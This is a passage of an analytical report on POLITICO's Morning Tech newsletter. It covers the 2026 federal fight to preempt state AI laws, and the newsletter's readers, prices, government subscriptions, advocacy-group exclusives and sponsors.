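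The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced it on 14 May before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described the replacement as "notice-based". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The administration therefore got a weaker law without a ruling on its legal theory.

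On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC only sought comment on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

Another draft order leaked in May. It would have let AI companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, to strengthen cybersecurity. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, and Axios (2026) published the draft the next day. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported that the document had leaked "far and wide" and mentioned POLITICO in connection with the leak. A subscriber who planned around the expected signing dates would have been wrong both times, first by three weeks in November 2025 and then because Trump refused to sign.

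The White House turned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of advanced models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The FTC also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, according to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. At the same time, the agency was proposing to limit what states could require of AI companies.

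### Preemption in Congress, March to December 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the four-page legislative framework that Trump's order had called for. It proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard," and Axios' *AI+ Government* considered it more a list of priorities than a plan.

A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she was committed to developing a federal standard. She gave the statement exclusively to a Washington Post newsletter, which reported it in *AI & Tech Brief: Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Morning Tech's competitors evidently get exclusives in the same way.

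Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that House Republicans had wanted ten years in 2025, and that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

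The two members then introduced the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

By October many Democrats feared that Republicans would push a preemption bill through the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, named two possible bills: the FRONTIER Act, which many Democrats rejected because of preemption, and a reported bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which seemed far from agreement. In her own framework, published that week, Cantwell called for constant oversight of advanced models and did not mention preemption.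 Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of the bills they discussed would pass in 2026.

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They still lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Any AI law will therefore need Republican votes and must also suit a president who wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*.

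Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within three days, a state could demand a report within one day but could not allow a week. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This is easy to judge for a deadline but much harder when comparing two different kinds of audit.

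As of 29 November, none of the past year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute. Republicans control Congress until 3 January 2027, so they still have a few weeks to try to pass one.

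## Who reads and pays for it, and how do they use it?

Morning Tech's readers work on technology policy, and their employers usually pay for the subscription. They include lobbyists, company and trade-group staff, congressional aides, agency officials, researchers and advocates. POLITICO sells the newsletter only as part of Pro, and the public figures on price and readership appear to cover only Pro as a whole.

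### The readers and what they use it for

Before Pro launched, Jim VandeHei said its intended customers were congressional and administration staff, lobbyists, think tanks, academics and perhaps some hedge funds (Meares, 2010, *Jim VandeHei Talks Politico Pro*). By April 2012, about a third of subscribers worked in government, including state and local government, and roughly another third worked for trade associations, think tanks and similar groups, according to Nieman Lab's *Politico Pro, one year in* (2012). Organisations held more than 95% of subscriptions. POLITICO has not published a more recent breakdown.

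Late on 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two Gulf companies. In the next day's issue, Miller reported the approval and its security conditions, quoted a think-tank analyst worried about the buyers' links to China, and listed a 10 a.m. House hearing on loopholes in export controls. A chip company's lobbyist could learn from one email what the government had decided, who was likely to object and where to be that morning. News of job moves is also useful to lobbyists. On 7 February 2024, Culhane reported that the AI company Cohere had hired Melika Carroll as its first head of government affairs, so other lobbyists knew whom to call there.

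Subscribers also use Pro to track their own interests. In 2012 they could list up to 25 terms, such as a client's name or a bill, and get every matching story by email. Most read Pro on their phones and spent little time on its website. An editor said in *How Politico Profited From an “Information Gap”* (2015), a business case study, that members of Congress have read Pro's alerts aloud during hearings while the reporter was still in the room.

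### What Pro costs

Pro's published prices are hard to compare because some are for one person and others for a whole organisation. The most recent price comes from Roush (2026), who relayed an Adweek article on POLITICO's energy newsletters. Digiday's *Politico now has 20,000 paid subscribers*, an undated article from Trump's first term, gives the fullest count of readers.

| Date | Price per year | Customers | Source |
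|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | $2,495 for the first person, $1,000 for each colleague | Not yet launched | Meares |
| April 2012 | $3,295 for one person, about $8,000 for five, for one subject area | Not disclosed | Nieman Lab |
| Mid-2015 | About $10,000 to more than $300,000 for an organisation | 1,800 organisations | *How Politico Profited* |
| Trump's first term | $8,000 for five people, more for institutions | Over 3,500 clients, 20,000 readers | Digiday |
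| July 2026 | "Several thousand dollars" for a basic subscription | Not disclosed | Roush |

Five people from the same organisation would have paid $6,495 for Pro at launch. The price for five later rose to $8,000, an increase of about 23%, and by then Pro covered 16 subject areas instead of three. Digiday made the increase look too large by comparing the $8,000 with $2,495, which was the launch price for one person.

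Most customers renew. POLITICO reported a renewal rate of 93% in 2015 and 90% in the Digiday article. These are the company's own figures, but they fit Pro's growing revenue. Pro brought in more than $100 million in 2023, over half of POLITICO's total, according to a Vanity Fair figure quoted in *How conspiracy theories about Politico led Trump to cancel subscriptions*, an NPR story on WBHM's site.

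### Federal subscriptions

Federal agencies spent $8.2 million on POLITICO subscriptions in 2024, CNN reported, citing the government's spending database. The health, interior and energy departments each paid more than $1 million, according to CBS News' *Trump makes misleading claims about government payments to Politico*. Some of the money was for E&E News, POLITICO's energy and environment service, and it is unclear how many officials received Morning Tech.

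Dyos (2025), *News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos*, includes a higher total from a senior POLITICO executive of more than $16 million a year. Congress reports its spending separately, which may explain part of the difference. In the first nine months of 2024, 38 House Republicans spent over $300,000 on POLITICO subscriptions, and Republican-led committees spent half a million dollars. Even the higher total would be around 16% of Pro's 2023 revenue, which is consistent with POLITICO's statement that most Pro subscriptions are private.

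These payments became a political issue after a technical fault caused POLITICO to miss its payroll on 4 February 2025. Pro-Trump influencers linked the missed payroll to the administration's funding freeze at USAID, the foreign aid agency, and posted screenshots of the spending database as evidence that the government had been subsidising POLITICO. The $8 million they cited was the total for all agencies. USAID had paid $24,000 that year, and WBHM reported that this was for E&E News.

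The next day White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt repeated the claim about USAID and announced that the government would cancel its POLITICO subscriptions. Trump then alleged, without evidence, that "billions of dollars" had gone to news outlets as a payoff for good stories about Democrats. Axios' *DOGE targets government media subscriptions after MAGA attacks* (2025) called the cancellations an easy way to undermine the media without legal hurdles.

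Several departments moved quickly to cut subscriptions. The Agriculture Department cancelled its POLITICO subscriptions from 5 February. Veterans Affairs ended a $178,000 contract, according to Fox News' *Department of Veterans Affairs cancels $178K in subscriptions to Politico Pro*. The State Department told embassies to drop news subscriptions that were not "mission critical" and made POLITICO one of the priorities for cancellation (Poynter's *News Suppression* lists the orders). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended subscriptions worth $458,919.

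An EPA spokesperson defended that decision in Blaze News' *‘Government shouldn’t subsidize poor journalism’* (2026). But the agencies were buying a service, not giving money to support an organisation, a distinction that Nicole Darnall, who studies government procurement at American University, made to NPR. Chris Mohr, who heads a trade group for business publishers, argued that officials need to know what is happening in the industries they deal with. Mohr's members sell such subscriptions, but regulators do need this information. It is still fair to ask whether each agency was paying for more subscriptions than its staff used.

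The cancellations were incomplete or temporary. Officials have since approved new contracts for Pro worth up to about half a million dollars, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Multi-Million-Dollar Media Ban Hypocrisy Exposed* (2026). One department effectively said it needed the service for its daily work. The new contracts equal only about 6% of what agencies spent in 2024, though that comparison leaves out any older contracts that survived.

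Blaze News, a conservative outlet, linked the lost subscriptions to POLITICO laying off 3% of its staff in January 2026 and deciding in June to close E&E News as a separate brand. POLITICO has not published revenue figures that would confirm or refute the link. But a POLITICO executive told Semafor that closing the brand involved no staff cuts, and the company was starting new energy newsletters at the same time, most of them for Pro subscribers.

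Trump brought up the $8.2 million again on 18 September 2026, when he banned POLITICO, CNN and MS NOW from the White House. The three outlets sued. On 13 October Judge Timothy Kelly blocked the ban because it had probably violated the reporters' constitutional rights, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026). *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (Folkenflik, 2026) reported that the ruling holds until a trial. The case is about reporters' access to the building and does not restore any subscriptions.

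### What a group gains from "First in MT"

A "First in MT" item shows an organisation's letter or report to readers who can act on it. Nothing in the public issues suggests that organisations pay for these items.

For example, on 20 November 2025 Miller reported on a letter that more than 250 groups, including Demand Progress and the Alphabet Workers Union, had sent to congressional leaders the day before. The groups wanted Congress to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the yearly defence bill. Miller put the item directly after a report on the negotiations, so staff working on the bill could read about the obstacles and the opposition together. Congress left the ban out, but the talks were already in trouble before the letter appeared, so the letter probably had little effect.

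The American Economic Liberties Project used an exclusive to get more attention for work it had already published. On 6 February 2024 it released a report arguing that too few companies control the US chip industry. The next day it sent the White House a letter asking for more of the government's chip subsidies to go to smaller companies, and gave Morning Tech the letter first. Culhane's item covered and linked to both documents. She quoted no critics, although large chipmakers would have had an obvious reason to object.

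The NewDEAL Forum's report on AI in state and local government was mostly about practical uses, such as faster permits and wildfire prevention. Mak presented it as a rebuke to Trump's order against state AI laws, which made it more relevant to readers in Washington. Route Fifty's *Leaders have ‘urgent responsibility’ on AI regulation and use, report says* (2026) covered the report in January 2026, further evidence that Mak's story appeared in December 2025, not in October 2026, the date on NewDEAL's website.

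An exclusive can include evidence from both sides. On 30 March 2022 Bordelon had early results from a survey by Small Business Majority, an advocacy group, in which 82% of 500 small-business owners supported updating the law to better protect consumers and small businesses. He added that a conservative group had just published a poll in which 61% of owners worried that new rules for large technology companies would hurt them. Readers could see from the two polls that the results probably depended on the questions.

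Groups with a press officer and a document ready to send have an advantage. An important problem is less likely to become a "First in MT" item if no organisation has written about it. Writers can make up for this with their own reporting, as Bordelon and Mui did when they obtained the draft executive order.

### Republished mentions

Many groups then use the coverage as publicity. NetChoice, a technology industry group, reposted a single paragraph from Politico's *Key Hill staffers to know on tech*. The paragraph, which begins "Industry rebuttal", quotes NetChoice's president but leaves out most of what he was rebutting. The American Economic Liberties Project reposted a March 2022 passage in which one of its directors called parts of a trade bill "controversial Big Tech giveaways". NewDEAL reposted one paragraph with a link to the full article.

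An elected official such as Senator Hickenlooper can use a mention in Morning Tech to show voters and colleagues that he is working on AI. An advocacy group can use one to show members and donors that people in Washington are paying attention.

The reposts also let people read a small part of a paid newsletter for free. In 2012 Pro's rules barred subscribers from sharing or forwarding its content. It is unclear whether those rules still apply or whether these organisations had permission. The footer of Demand Progress's copy shows that POLITICO sent the email to one of its own reporters, so the group may have received it from the newsroom.

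### Sponsor messages

Subscribers pay for Morning Tech, but some issues also carry advertising. A November 2025 issue by Miller ran ads against the App Store Freedom Act, a bill that would make the largest app stores allow rival stores and payment systems. The sponsor was a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which warned of malware and fraud and asked Congress to reject the bill. Miller did not write about the bill in that issue.

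The advertiser was paying to reach many of the same people that advocacy groups reach through exclusives. POLITICO has long done well from such advertising. In 2010, VandeHei told Meares that the company was "a dominant number one" in the issue advertising market.

A sponsor with a stake in a bill gives the newsletter a financial reason to criticise that sponsor's side less. Bordelon's March 2022 issue, published two days before the free edition ended, is a useful test because the sponsor's messages and the news covered the same bill. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, paid for messages against two antitrust bills, which it said would hurt small developers. One of the bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would stop large platforms from favouring their own products.

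The coverage did not favour the sponsor. Bordelon gave a prominent item to the Small Business Majority survey and mentioned an event that afternoon with Amy Klobuchar, the senator behind that bill. He also wrote that supporters and opponents of such bills both "like to claim they're fighting for small businesses", as ACT did in its advertisement. In both issues POLITICO labelled the messages and named the sponsor, so readers could tell them from the news. But one issue is not enough evidence to rule out subtler effects, such as a writer never pursuing a story.

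### Who is left out

Morning Tech's price gives richer organisations an advantage. Anyone can read a bill or watch a hearing for free, but Pro's customers pay to learn who is negotiating and what is likely to happen next. This costs several thousand dollars a year, which a large company can easily afford but a small charity may not be able to.

Tim Grieve, Pro's first editor, argued in 2012 that Pro also benefits people who read POLITICO for free. He told Nieman Lab that without Pro's revenue, POLITICO might have only one technology reporter and could not cover a major story with the same force. His argument is good for big stories, which POLITICO can also publish on its free site, but weaker for daily detail, especially since the free edition of Morning Tech ended in 2022.

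The paid model also encourages reporters to write for insiders. Grieve told his staff to leave out background that subscribers already knew, which saves experts time but makes stories harder for anyone else to follow. The issues of 7 February 2024 and 20 November 2025 also quoted a narrow range of people: officials, company representatives, analysts, advocates and anonymous political sources. Neither issue quoted a worker whose job AI had changed or a voter who had received the fake Biden call.

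POLITICO says its subscribers come from "across the ideological spectrum". This is its best defence against a charge of bias, because a newsletter that regularly favoured one side would risk losing the other. The high renewal rates suggest that customers find Pro useful, but they don't show whether it serves people who don't subscribe.

Pro's business and editorial teams met every week to discuss what clients were interested in, according to Digiday. An executive said there was a "firewall" and that the business side did not tell journalists what to cover. Miller's issue included two requests for readers to fill out a survey about what mattered to them in technology news, described as a chance to "shape the first thing you read every day". The meetings and the survey give existing subscribers more say than outsiders in what the newsletter covers, though there is no public evidence that sales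 staff have influenced a Morning Tech story.
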